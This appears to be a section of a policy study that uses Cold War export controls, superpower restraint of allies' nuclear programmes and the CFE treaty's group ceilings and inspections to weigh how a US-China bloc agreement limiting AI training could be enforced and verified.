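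Norwegian police found more than the Americans had alleged. They examined 141 controllers that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987, and concluded that selling 112 of them broke CoCom's rules. About half of those were three-axis models, which Norway would probably have licensed if Kongsberg had asked. Another 32 dated from a period when CoCom's members disagreed about what the rules covered. Wicken counts only 17 controllers that gave the Soviet Union technology beyond what CoCom would accept. Inspectors under an AI agreement could also reach very different totals, depending on whether they counted every undeclared chip or only forbidden training runs.

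### Who punished the companies

Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year. King's College London cites an estimate that the ban cost the company more than $100 million, over three times the value of the two sales. The chairman and president of its parent company, Toshiba, resigned, although investigators had no evidence that Toshiba knew of the deal. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its sales manager.

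Both countries' laws were badly suited to the case. Norway had never made it a crime to break CoCom's rules, so the police could charge people only with giving the ministry false information. Japan had a three-year limit on prosecutions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives of later supplying parts and software, but prosecutors were too late to charge them over the machines. Kumagai wrote his letter less than three years after the first deliveries, so Japan may have lost the chance to bring the main charge by responding slowly.

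The Japanese government amended its trade law to raise the maximum prison sentence from three years to five and the maximum export ban from one year to three. It also promised to double its licensing staff. The Norwegian government proposed extending the time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten, introducing random checks on companies, and adding about 50 percent more licensing staff. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1988 that American officials saw a vast improvement in Japan's enforcement. They still disliked having the trade ministry in charge of it, because that ministry's main job was to promote exports.

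Many members of Congress wanted the United States to punish the companies itself. Senator Jake Garn proposed to ban imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg for two to five years, and to open talks on compensation for the cost of new defences. The Reagan administration opposed the plan, arguing that other countries might retaliate and allies would become less willing to take part in CoCom. Large American companies that depended on Toshiba's parts also lobbied against it. Congress still included the Garn amendment in its 1988 trade act. The Pentagon had already stopped signing new contracts with both companies in June 1987, and Kongsberg had lost its automatic licence to buy American technology.

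It is hard to tell how much of the reform was due to embarrassment and how much to these threats. In June 1987, just as senators were demanding sanctions, the Norwegian prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, promised President Reagan a new law. Her government also insisted that a Norwegian company should answer to Norwegian courts. Wicken thinks the police investigated so thoroughly partly to convince the Americans that US penalties were unnecessary.

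This comes close to in-group policing as Fearon and Laitin describe it, with Norway as the culprit's group and the United States as the victim. Norway punished its own company because it could expect something worse if it did not. It could also punish Kongsberg without appearing to give in to a foreign power, since the company had lied to a Norwegian ministry.

### How much damage the sale did

King's College London gives a range of $1 billion to $100 billion for the alleged damage to the US Navy. One Pentagon official expected the United States to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on submarine detection over 15 to 20 years to offset the Soviet gains. Some American politicians said the machines had cut Soviet submarine noise to a twentieth of its earlier level.

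Wicken's evidence suggests a smaller effect. American naval officers said the submarines were quieter because a new generation of designs had better hulls and engines as well as better propellers. Norwegian experts, and probably American ones, thought Soviet workers could already finish quiet propellers by hand, though slowly. If so, the machines mainly let the shipyard make more quiet propellers, which still mattered for a fleet of about 300 submarines.

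According to the Los Angeles Times, Toshiba argued that the Soviet Union already had similar French equipment. Some evidence supports this. Between 1974 and 1976, Kongsberg supplied controllers for five-axis machines that a French company sold to Soviet customers, including the same Leningrad shipyard. France did not submit the sale to CoCom because, unlike the United States and Britain, it did not think the embargo covered the whole package.

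Such a wide range of estimates makes it hard to choose a fair penalty. Supporters of sanctions had reason to prefer the high figures, and the Norwegian government the low ones. If an American ally carried out a secret training run, the United States and the ally could have the same argument about how much the ally had gained. China would have to decide whom to believe, and it might prudently accept the higher estimate.

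### The pipeline quarrel of 1982

After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan punished the Soviet Union by banning American companies from supplying a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The ban stopped General Electric from exporting rotors for compressors that European companies were to supply. In June 1982 he extended it to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made oil and gas equipment under American licences, barring them from supplying the pipeline even under contracts they had already signed.

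European governments saw Soviet gas as a fairly cheap substitute for uncertain Middle Eastern oil supplies, and the pipeline orders as a source of jobs, according to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline*. France ordered its companies to honour their Soviet contracts. Britain did the same under a 1980 law on the protection of trading interests, which the trade minister had invoked against the American rules, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1982). The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) called the extension of American jurisdiction unlawful under international law.

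The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that by October, French, British, Italian and German companies had all defied the ban. The United States retaliated by denying some American exports to companies that had shipped equipment. This could hurt a French company, but the company still had to obey the French government's orders. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, although conditions in Poland had hardly improved.

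The United States had also weakened its case by resuming grain sales to the Soviet Union. A commentary in Riddle argues that this reluctance to bear costs damaged American credibility and ultimately doomed the sanctions. The grain sales probably mattered, since the United States was asking Europeans to give up industrial orders while American farmers kept their customers. But European governments also objected to American law being applied to companies on their soil, and continuing the grain embargo would not have removed that objection.

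### When the allies followed and when they refused

In *Economic Containment*, a history of CoCom, Mastanduno distinguishes economic warfare, which aims to weaken a rival's whole economy, from a strategic embargo, which covers only goods of military value. In Mastanduno's account, CoCom adopted economic warfare in its first decade and then abandoned it. The United States tried to revive it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland, but the allies rejected it during the pipeline dispute. The strategic embargo lasted much longer. It weakened in the 1970s as members competed for exports, and American governments worked to strengthen it in the 1980s.

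According to CoCom's own figures, its embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. By then the United States had become the main source of requests for exceptions, so it was poorly placed to urge restraint on its allies.

The distinction also helps to explain why Washington got more from Norway and Japan than it had from the Europeans in 1982. The propeller machines fell under a strategic embargo that the Norwegian and Japanese governments had accepted, and companies in both countries had broken it by lying. The pipeline ban was a new demand, made after the contracts had been signed and for a political aim in Poland. It also affected four large allies at once, so none of them had to refuse alone. Two cases cannot show whether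 the number of allies or the nature of the demand mattered more. The European resistance to the 2026 chip equipment bill also involves a new demand on several allies.

A bloc leader would probably do better at enforcing AI limits that its allies had already accepted than at imposing new ones in a crisis. CoCom members took time to agree on new limits. Between 1954 and 1975, they reviewed their control lists only once every three or four years. AI limits would need revising far more often, since better training methods can make a given amount of computation more dangerous within months. The allies would have to agree in advance to accept such revisions, or the leader would have to win their consent each time.

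## American and Soviet restraint of their allies' nuclear programmes

Under CoCom, one bloc leader tried to keep its allies from trading with a rival. With nuclear weapons, both the United States and the Soviet Union had a reason to restrain their own allies' programmes, and each benefited when the other did so. This is the closest case to two rivals policing their own sides, and some proposals for an AI agreement use it as a model.

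The two superpowers drafted most of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each state signed for itself, so neither superpower formally answered for its allies. Only the pressure each put on its allies, mostly in private and outside the treaty, resembled a bloc arrangement.

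### Why the superpowers changed course

Until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting certain allies have nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that experience changed their minds. By the mid-1960s France, which had tested a bomb in 1960, was at odds with the United States in NATO, and China, which tested one in 1964, had fallen out with the Soviet Union. A nuclear-armed ally strengthened its side against the rival but was harder to lead. Once both superpowers worried more about losing control of their allies, they were willing to make sacrifices to stop others from getting nuclear weapons.

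Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it and acted at the expense of other states. Each needed the other's cooperation because coercing a determined state takes a lot of resources and is risky to do alone. If Washington punished an ally and Moscow then offered that ally help, the United States could lose the ally without stopping its weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman present evidence that both powers refused to assist or reassure states that were seeking nuclear weapons. An AI restraint agreement between blocs would need a similar rule. If the United States cut off an ally's chip supply for cheating, China would have to refuse to supply that ally, even if it wanted to win the ally over.

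Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model combines two older explanations of the NPT. In one, most states willingly gave up the bomb in exchange for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. In the other, the nuclear powers formed a cartel and imposed the treaty on everyone else. They argue that the superpowers had to coerce some states, but could do so only because most complied willingly. Willingness also depended on coercion, since a government is more likely to give up nuclear weapons if it expects the superpowers to stop its neighbours from building them.

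Suppose that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is worth 10 units of effort to each superpower, and that coercing one state takes 2 units, which they split equally. Coercing three holdouts would take 3 units from each superpower, well below what success is worth, but coercing twelve would take 12, and both would do better to give up. A bloc leader could likewise discipline one defiant ally more easily than half its bloc.

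Coe and Vaynman tested their theory of superpower collusion on a data set of superpower reactions to states that failed to join or comply with the NPT, and found support for its predictions. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to earlier studies. The evidence supports their theory more strongly than this conclusion, because some of the states might have stopped pursuing nuclear weapons anyway.

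Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that the superpowers were better at preventing proliferation once their rivalry eased. The dates when countries acquired the bomb offer a rough check on this claim. Seven states, including the superpowers themselves, acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, and only two did between 1975 and 1990. Excluding the superpowers, a new nuclear power appeared about every six years in the earlier period and every eight years in the later one, which is a small improvement. The improvement looks somewhat larger if one allows for the spread of nuclear technology, which should have made the bomb easier to build.

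### Parity and the German question

In a review published in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, the historian Leopoldo Nuti argues that the change owed more to the growth of Soviet nuclear forces than to trouble with France and China. As long as the United States was safe from a Soviet strike, it could station missiles with its European allies and even give them some control over the weapons. By 1960 a congressional committee was finding that American control at some European bases was dangerously weak. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, a war started with an ally's weapon could destroy the United States. Both superpowers then wanted to stabilise Europe, and above all to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands.

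A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said the treaty was directed against West Germany, according to documents that the historian Balázs Szalontai found and Nuti quotes. The diplomat thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one would bring the danger of a third world war.

The timing does not settle the argument, because the French and Chinese tests, the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet build-up all came within a few years of one another. The political scientist Nicholas Miller notes in Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), *Forum, No. 8*, that the superpowers made the compromises needed for the NPT only after the shock of the Chinese test, which fits Coe and Vaynman's account somewhat better. The superpowers' later leniency towards India and Pakistan fits Nuti's account, since it suggests they cared about some bombs far more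 than others. The historian James Cameron's view allows for both accounts. He bases it on the superpowers' use of arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance and on Washington's efforts to honour its commitments to allies.

The two accounts imply different conditions for repeating the arrangement. If Coe and Vaynman are right, it mainly requires two leaders who fear that powerful allies will stop following them. On Nuti's account, the leaders must also feel vulnerable to each other, and it helps if one side has an ally that the other especially fears. It isn't obvious which American ally's AI programme would worry China as much as the prospect of a West German bomb worried Moscow.

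### A treaty for most states and private deals for a few

The superpowers did not treat all countries alike, and Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, explains why a mixture of methods was cheaper. In the model, each state has a local rival. A state that arms alone gains *z*, which measures how intense the rivalry is, and pays *c* to build the weapons. If only its rival arms, it loses *z*, and if both arm, each pays *c* and gains nothing. The nuclear powers offer a reward *a* for joining the treaty and threaten a punishment *d* for staying out. A state will join if

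*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*.

The reward and the threat together must be worth at least what the state gives up by not arming.

Suppose three states need rewards of 1, 3 and 8 to give up their nuclear programmes. A treaty with the same terms for everyone must offer each state 8, or 24 in all, to persuade the most reluctant. Separate deals would require only 12 in rewards but take three negotiations. The best solution in Verdier's model is a treaty that satisfies the states with little to give up, combined with private rewards and threats for those in the middle, and exclusion and punishment for those that would need too large a reward.

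Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco joined quickly on the treaty's terms alone. Most members of NATO and the Soviet bloc were ready to sign because they already had a superpower's protection. Some countries' decisions depended on what others did. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans that Sweden could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly, and that its choice would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. By restraining West Germany, Washington could therefore also influence Sweden, a neutral country outside its alliance.

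Verdier treats the nuclear powers as a single actor, so the model cannot explain why two rivals would keep working together. But it does show that a leader's pressure can supplement a treaty that makes each state responsible for its own compliance. An AI restraint agreement could work the same way. China would keep its own legal claim on each American ally, and American pressure would also help enforce it.

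The treaty's inspectors could not have done the monitoring alone, because they visited only the sites that governments declared and, before 1991, had never made a special inspection of a suspect site. Finding secret programmes fell mostly to national intelligence services, above all American ones.

### South Korea and Taiwan

According to Bell (2023), scholars have credited the United States with coercing or persuading West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to give up nuclear programmes. South Korea is the clearest example of a bloc leader doing this quickly.

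South Korea began a formal programme to develop nuclear weapons technology around the end of 1974, and in 1975 American officials correctly concluded that it was trying to build a bomb. Part of the evidence was the South Korean government's public announcement that it would buy a reprocessing plant from France. Such a plant separates plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, from used reactor fuel. American officials also decided to improve their surveillance of South Korean nuclear sites.

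The United States had considerable leverage over South Korea as its largest trading partner, the main buyer of its debt, a supplier of its nuclear materials and its military protector. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, report that American officials threatened to cut military aid worth $225 million a year, and made loans for South Korea's nuclear industry conditional on ratifying the NPT. According to Verdier, American officials also threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, but promised to keep American troops in the country. South Korea suspended its talks on the French plant in January 1976 and the whole programme that December.

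The bloc leader in this case saw its ally's violation within about a year and ended it, at least formally, about a year later. That compares well with the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair, in which the machines sold to the Soviet Union were running before Washington knew about them. Even so, the episode took about two years. A bomb programme is slow enough to allow that, but the response window in Gan's example of an AI pause is never longer than a year.

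Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, is less impressed by American restraint of South Korea. The country was an easy target because its nuclear programme was at an early stage, and the programme did not stop for good. In 1977 the new American president, Jimmy Carter, planned to withdraw all American ground troops, and fears of a South Korean bomb returned. That year a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States give South Korea the same nuclear protection as Japan. This baffled the ambassador, since South Korea already had a defence treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal, but South Korea continued to violate inspection rules into the early 1980s.

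The United States similarly used its position as Taiwan's protector and supplier to stop a reprocessing project in 1975 and 1976, but Taiwan later resumed suspicious work. Lanoszka concludes that preventing an ally's interest in nuclear weapons is easier than ending it. A bloc leader would therefore have to keep inspecting an ally for years after the ally closed an AI project.

It is less clear what rivals could see of this discipline. Carnegie and Carson classify the United States as having publicised a violation in both cases, but they count private warnings to other governments and authorised leaks to newspapers as publicity. Lanoszka says that Washington acted quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan. Both descriptions can be accurate. A Chinese official in 1976 could have read anonymous American remarks in the press and confirmed that South Korea had ratified the treaty, but neither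 would have proved that the weapons work had stopped.

### Suppliers on the leader's own side

South Korea would have bought its plant from another American ally. Washington therefore had to restrain sellers as well as buyers, and it found some sellers harder to manage than the Soviet Union. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil nuclear power stations and plants for enriching uranium and reprocessing fuel. The deal did not break the NPT, which Brazil had not signed, and West Germany's motive was commercial.

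The United States pressed West Germany to cancel the sale, and West Germany refused. In her review of research on the dispute for the 2015 forum, Jane Vaynman notes that the sale still slowed and that the parties never fully carried it out. She sees this as a compromise in which Washington gave up neither its nuclear policy nor its alliance. European governments had similar reasons to resist American pressure but failed to resist it together. They were more united in the 1982 pipeline dispute, and they are again in 2026 over chip equipment.

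After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States organised the main exporters into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on limits for sensitive sales. The Soviet Union supported the idea early on. France held out, and Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, complained that the West European allies had been the most troublesome. Moscow stood to benefit from the rules and had few sales to lose, while France and West Germany were competing for customers. Similarly, China might accept a limit on AI more readily than a US ally whose companies would lose sales because of it.

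### The Soviet side

The Soviet Union had fewer allies to restrain. Lanoszka counts about thirty states that have at least considered acquiring nuclear weapons since 1945. More than half were aligned with the United States, and only three had defence pacts with the Soviet Union: China, North Korea and Romania. By the 1970s, five of fourteen NATO allies had considered nuclear weapons, compared with one of seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance in Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union controlled its allies more tightly, but the difference may also reflect the greater wealth and technical skill of America's allies.

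Romania was the exception in the Warsaw Pact. Moscow had less hold over it because Soviet troops had left in 1958 and it could talk to both the West and China. In the 1960s it sought nuclear technology through trade with the West. Romania joined the NPT, but its leaders had little faith in the treaty. In the 2015 forum, Gheorghe describes a September 1975 conversation in which a Chinese vice-premier told Ilie Verdet, a senior Romanian official, that Washington regarded treaties as paper that could be torn up at any time. Verdet agreed that many had never been anything more.

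North Korea shows what can happen when a bloc leader stops protecting an ally. According to Verdier, Soviet promises of protection lost credibility in the late 1980s, the new Russian government withdrew them in 1991, and North Korea then sped up its nuclear programme. It later left the NPT and built a bomb. By withdrawing its protection, Moscow gave North Korea more reason to want nuclear weapons and lost much of its influence over the country.

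### Discipline and protection

An ally that fears abandonment may want its own bomb, so threatening to abandon it could make the problem worse. Lanoszka makes this objection to scholars who credit such threats with stopping allied programmes. Lanoszka argues that allies judge a promise of protection mainly by the troops stationed on their soil, and that they begin to reconsider nuclear weapons when they expect a large withdrawal. The guarantor then does best to use its economic and technological power. The United States did roughly this in South Korea, where it threatened to cut off reactor fuel and promised to keep its troops in place.

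A threat to withdraw protection can still work if the ally believes it will be safe once it complies. The threat fails if the ally expects the guarantor to leave anyway, because the ally then gains nothing by complying.

Many allies now have such doubts. American political divisions over defending Europe have made Washington's promises less credible, and public support in South Korea and Poland for having their own nuclear weapons or sharing American ones has remained strong. Pugwash (2026), an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, warned in April of emerging political support for acquiring them in Eastern Europe, the Middle East and East Asia. It also saw a risk in talks about extending nuclear protection to more European states. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) argues that competition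 between the great powers is eroding the cooperation that non-proliferation has depended on.

Political support is still far from a weapons programme, but it has grown as confidence in American protection has weakened, as Lanoszka's theory would predict. An American ally might want its own advanced AI for the same reason. Washington could then probably restrain it more effectively by withholding chips than by threatening to leave, provided the ally could not buy enough chips elsewhere.

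### Programmes the superpowers tolerated

American officials estimated in 1961 that Israel would have a nuclear weapon by about 1967, and by 1969 they had concluded that it had one. They had offered guarantees and military aid, and threatened to reduce American support, but Israel continued its programme. Kissinger, then the national security adviser, thought that no Israeli prime minister could give up something so valuable.

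In September 1969 President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached a private understanding that Israel would neither test a nuclear weapon nor announce that it had one. In return, Nixon probably promised not to press Israel to give up the programme or join the NPT. American officials feared that an open Israeli arsenal would lead Arab states to seek their own weapons or Soviet nuclear protection. Kissinger wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". The New York Times reported on the arsenal in 1970, but officials had expected leaks and hoped that the remaining doubt would still delay other countries by five to ten years.

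Carter's administration opposed Pakistan's nuclear programme, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that Washington still objected to the programme but would set the objection aside for now. The Reagan administration later made arrangements with Pakistan and South Africa similar to the one with Israel.

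The political scientists Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller defend these deals as a second-best form of non-proliferation, because they prevented open tests that might have led to others. Nuti replies that the United States settled for second best because it gave priority to the Cold War. Evidence supports both views. Washington kept pressing for restraint after it failed to stop the programmes, but it would probably have pressed harder if the countries had been less useful to it.

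Soviet policy towards India, a partner though not a formal ally, followed a similar course. In 1967 and 1968 India's criticism of the NPT annoyed Moscow, which feared that West Germany would follow India's example. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's nuclear test in May 1974. By then West Germany had signed the treaty, and a nuclear-armed India could help to balance China.

Both powers were thus most lenient when they needed the ally or partner against someone else. A bloc leader in an AI agreement would be tempted to do the same, especially in a crisis with its rival, when the rival would be least inclined to excuse a violation. The superpowers could overlook some of each other's failures because they already had large arsenals, and a few Israeli or Indian bombs did not change the balance between them. A secret training run by an American ally might be much harder for China to overlook.

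### Why an informed power hides what it finds

Carnegie and Carson ask why a country that wants a rule to survive would conceal evidence that somebody has broken it. They find that loyalty to allies does not explain when the United States did so. It hid what it knew about the nuclear programmes of Israel, Pakistan, India, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq, although India and Iraq were not its allies. It disclosed the programmes of South Korea and Taiwan, although both were allies.

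The model has three players: a possible violator, an enforcer that can see what the violator does, and another state that cannot. If the enforcer reveals a violation, the violator can stop, or carry on and accept punishment. The other state then decides whether to break the rule too. It may do so because the violation threatens it directly, or because it concludes that fewer countries respect the rule than it had thought.

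The enforcer discloses a violation it can reverse, because the other state then sees that the rule works. It also discloses a violation it cannot reverse if no other state is likely to respond by arming, as with Brazil. American officials did not expect pressure to stop Brazil's programme, but Brazil and its neighbour Argentina had been talking about nuclear matters since 1967, and neither thought the other meant to build a bomb. The enforcer hides a violation when it cannot reverse it and expects disclosure to lead to more violations, as in the Israeli case.

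Fearon and Laitin's model suggests that a leader would cover up for an ally to avoid a quarrel, but here even a leader that cares only about the agreement has a reason to conceal an ally's violation. If American officials discovered that an ally had secretly trained a forbidden AI model and could not make the ally delete it, they might say nothing, because China would otherwise restart its own programme.

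### What a leader's silence tells the rival

In Carnegie and Carson's model, hiding a violation from another state works only if that state is uncertain how much the violator wants the weapon or how severely the enforcer can punish the violator. A state that knows both can work out what has happened without seeing the evidence. Otherwise, it has to judge how likely it is that silence conceals a violation.

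The equations in the paper's appendix imply a limit to how much doubt a state will accept about whether another state is secretly violating the rule. Let *w* be what the first state gains by complying, *b* what it would gain from violating the rule if nobody else did, and *d* the extra security it gets from matching a violator. It keeps complying as long as it thinks the chance of a hidden violation is below (*w* − *b*)/*d*. If *w* is 3, *b* is 1 and *d* is 8, the limit is 25 percent. The more dangerous it is to be left behind, the larger *d* is and the less doubt the state will tolerate. For advanced AI, *d* could be very large.

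Suppose that each American ally has a 90 percent chance of complying, a 5 percent chance of cheating in a way that Washington can stop, and a 5 percent chance of cheating in a way that it cannot. Washington reports the violations it has stopped and keeps quiet about the others. If it has reported nothing about an ally, the chance that the ally is cheating is 5 in 95, or about 5 percent, a risk China can accept. But if Washington has ten such allies and has reported nothing about any of them, the chance that at least one is cheating is about 42 percent. China would then abandon the agreement, even though all ten might be complying.

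Honest reports about other cases would not help a rival much, because a leader that discloses only the violations it has corrected can build up a long record of candour without ever reporting one it failed to stop. The United States was watching both South Korea's programme and Israel's, but South Korea's became known while Israel's, which a rival would have had far more need to know about, stayed officially secret.

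Carnegie and Carson suggest giving the monitoring to a body with less freedom to choose what it reports, such as an international organisation. They think worries about concealed programmes may partly explain why governments strengthened the International Atomic Energy Agency after 1990. In a restraint agreement between blocs, inspectors could send their findings to both leaders at the same time. China would then learn of some violations that Washington could not reverse, and might leave the agreement because of them. But it would no longer have to treat American silence about ten compliant allies as a possible sign of cheating.

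## The treaty on conventional forces between NATO and the Warsaw Pact

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE treaty, set equal ceilings for NATO and the Warsaw Pact on five kinds of non-nuclear weapon, including tanks, artillery and aircraft. By contrast, the superpowers never promised in writing to answer for their allies' nuclear programmes. The CFE treaty is a close precedent for an AI agreement with bloc ceilings, although the Warsaw Pact dissolved before the treaty took effect.

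### Sixteen years of talks about troop numbers

An earlier attempt to limit both alliances, the talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions in central Europe, opened in Vienna in 1973 and closed in February 1989 without an agreement. According to *On-Site Inspections Under the CFE Treaty*, Harahan and Kuhn's official history of the American inspection agency, NATO wanted both alliances to come down to 700,000 ground troops each, or 900,000 including air forces. The Warsaw Pact wanted every country to cut its forces by 15 percent and then have its own limit. National limits would have restricted the West German army, and Bluth, drawing on newly available archives, concludes that the Warsaw Pact was trying to do that while keeping its own advantages.

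The two sides also disagreed about how many troops the Warsaw Pact had, with NATO's estimate well over 100,000 higher than the Pact's own figure. Under NATO's plan, the size of the cut depended on which figure was right. If NATO counted 1.1 million Pact troops and the Pact counted 1 million, the Pact would have to withdraw 200,000 by NATO's count to reach 900,000, but only 100,000 by its own. A 15 percent cut would come to 165,000 or 150,000, so the disagreement would matter much less. But NATO would still have been unable to tell whether the troops had left, since the Americans knew of no satisfactory way to verify cuts in personnel.

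Western sources also disagreed with one another. In 1988 the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London estimated that NATO had slightly more troops than the Warsaw Pact, while NATO published figures showing a large Warsaw Pact advantage. NATO attributed the discrepancy to differences in counting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*.

Jonathan Dean, a former American negotiator, thought the data dispute was the main remaining obstacle. In *Soviets and US -- edging closer to an agreement at Vienna* (January 1986), he expected rapid progress once the two sides settled it. Bluth's account of eastern aims gives some reason to doubt this, because a government that wants to keep an advantage has little interest in accurate figures.

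The dispute lost its importance when Soviet policy changed. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, accepted that the side with more weapons should make larger cuts and that foreign inspectors could check them. The Warsaw Pact published its own troop figures in January 1989, but a European diplomat told the Los Angeles Times, in *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*, that the figures would probably not be crucial. NATO now cared more about the final limits and verifying them than about agreeing on a starting point. Counting was also easier in the new talks, which opened that March, because they dealt with weapons such as tanks instead of soldiers.

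### Equal ceilings, separate promises

Twenty-two states signed the treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. Its text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), divides them into two "groups of States Parties", the sixteen members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact. French negotiators had insisted on this term so that the treaty would not name either alliance. The treaty's limits covered the land from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, and the states had 40 months after it took effect to meet them.

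The table compares the limits with the holdings that states declared in November 1990, which Harahan and Kuhn reproduce.

| Weapon | Ceiling for each group | Limit for any one state | Declared by the eastern group | Declared by the western group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 33,191 | 25,091 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 42,949 | 34,453 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 26,953 | 20,620 |
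| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 8,372 | 5,939 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,701 | 1,736 |

The treaty limited any one state to about a third of what both groups could hold together, so one member could still have two thirds of its own group's tanks. In practice this restricted only the Soviet Union, which had declared 20,694 tanks, while no other state had more than 7,133.

Each group could have met its ceiling and still massed its tanks at the border, so the treaty set further limits for a series of zones. Koulik and Kokoski (1991) explain in *Verification of the CFE Treaty* that these limits were meant to make an attack at short notice harder. In the central zone, which included Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, each group could keep no more than 7,500 tanks in active units. A separate limit covered the northern and southern flanks.

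The members of each group divided its ceilings among themselves, and every state told all the others its own maximum. A state could later raise its maximum with 90 days' notice, but if the increase would take the group over a ceiling, another member had to make a matching cut. Each state was solely responsible for staying within its own maximum, so neither group had a leader that answered for the other members. If Hungary had kept too many tanks, NATO governments would have complained to Hungary, and the Soviet Union would have had no obligation to them.

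Each state also had to supply detailed figures on its forces and accept a quota of inspections. It could not refuse an inspection of a declared site, but it could refuse a "challenge" inspection elsewhere. The treaty forbade states to evade verification by inspecting members of their own group. Without this rule, Bulgaria might have used up Romania's quota with friendly visits, leaving fewer inspections for NATO. Fearon and Laitin describe groups that police their own members, but the treaty's negotiators relied on inspectors from the other side.

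CFE inspectors compared individual sites with what each state had declared, so they made little use of the greater accuracy that a group total can offer. The group ceilings were useful mainly because they let allies rearrange their forces without renegotiating the treaty.

The treaty created a Joint Consultative Group of all the signatories to handle disputes. Any state could raise any issue there, but the group decided by consensus, so a state accused of cheating could block a finding against itself.

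### How NATO shared out inspections

The treaty had no central inspectorate, so each group had to organise its own inspections of the other. NATO's members set up a committee in 1990 to coordinate their visits and manage the data, according to NATO's *Verification Coordinating Committee (VCC)*.

The committee's first large task was to fit 251 inspections of eastern sites into the 120 days after the treaty took effect in July 1992. According to Harahan and Kuhn, the committee assigned each ally a three-day period and a country to visit, and let the ally choose the site. This prevented two teams from arriving at the same base and kept the allies within the limit of two inspections in a country at once. It also ensured that more than a few allies could inspect Russia, as most of them wanted to.

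The allies argued over how many inspections each could conduct. A simple rule would have matched each ally's share of NATO's inspections to its share of the inspections NATO had to accept, which would have given the United States 8 percent. The Americans wanted more because they had experienced inspectors and could pay for them, while European governments wanted to check for themselves what was happening on their continent. The United States got 45 inspections, or 18 percent. Some smaller allies gave up theirs on condition that their inspectors could join American teams.

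The treaty also barred any one state from carrying out more than half of the inspections that another had to accept in a year. The United States therefore could not carry out all the inspections of the Soviet Union's successors, and NATO's findings did not depend on one government's honesty. The allies shared the results, so even a country that sent few teams could learn from all 251 visits.

American analysts had considered false alarms before the treaty was complete. *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation* lists the decisions that would determine how many inspections NATO needed, including the chance of detecting a violation and the chance of falsely accusing the Warsaw Pact. An AI agreement would also need both probabilities, and the governments would have to choose them jointly if they wanted to agree later on whether an alarm was serious.

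### The missing Soviet weapons

The Soviet data raised the first alarm, before any inspections had taken place. The delegations exchanged military data in Vienna on 18 November 1990, the day before the treaty was signed, and the Soviet figures seemed far too low. American officials told President Bush that 20,000 to 40,000 weapons were unaccounted for, and the number of Soviet sites open to inspection had fallen from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

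Soviet diplomats replied that the army had moved much of the equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. Harahan and Kuhn put these transfers at more than 50,000 items. The transfers were legal because nobody had yet signed the treaty, though they looked like an attempt to get around it. The Soviet foreign minister had also sent the figures to his American counterpart in October. It took about two months to find out that the original alarm was mostly false. By January 1991 American intelligence estimated that the real discrepancy was probably only 2,000 to 3,000 items, roughly a tenth of the first estimate.

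A second problem remained because the Soviet Union argued that the treaty did not cover three army divisions it had reassigned to its naval infantry, a new coastal defence force, or the armoured vehicles it had given to the forces that ran its nuclear missiles. According to the American government's commentary, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments*, this left almost 5,500 weapons outside the limits. All 21 other signatories rejected the argument, including the five other members of the Soviet Union's group.

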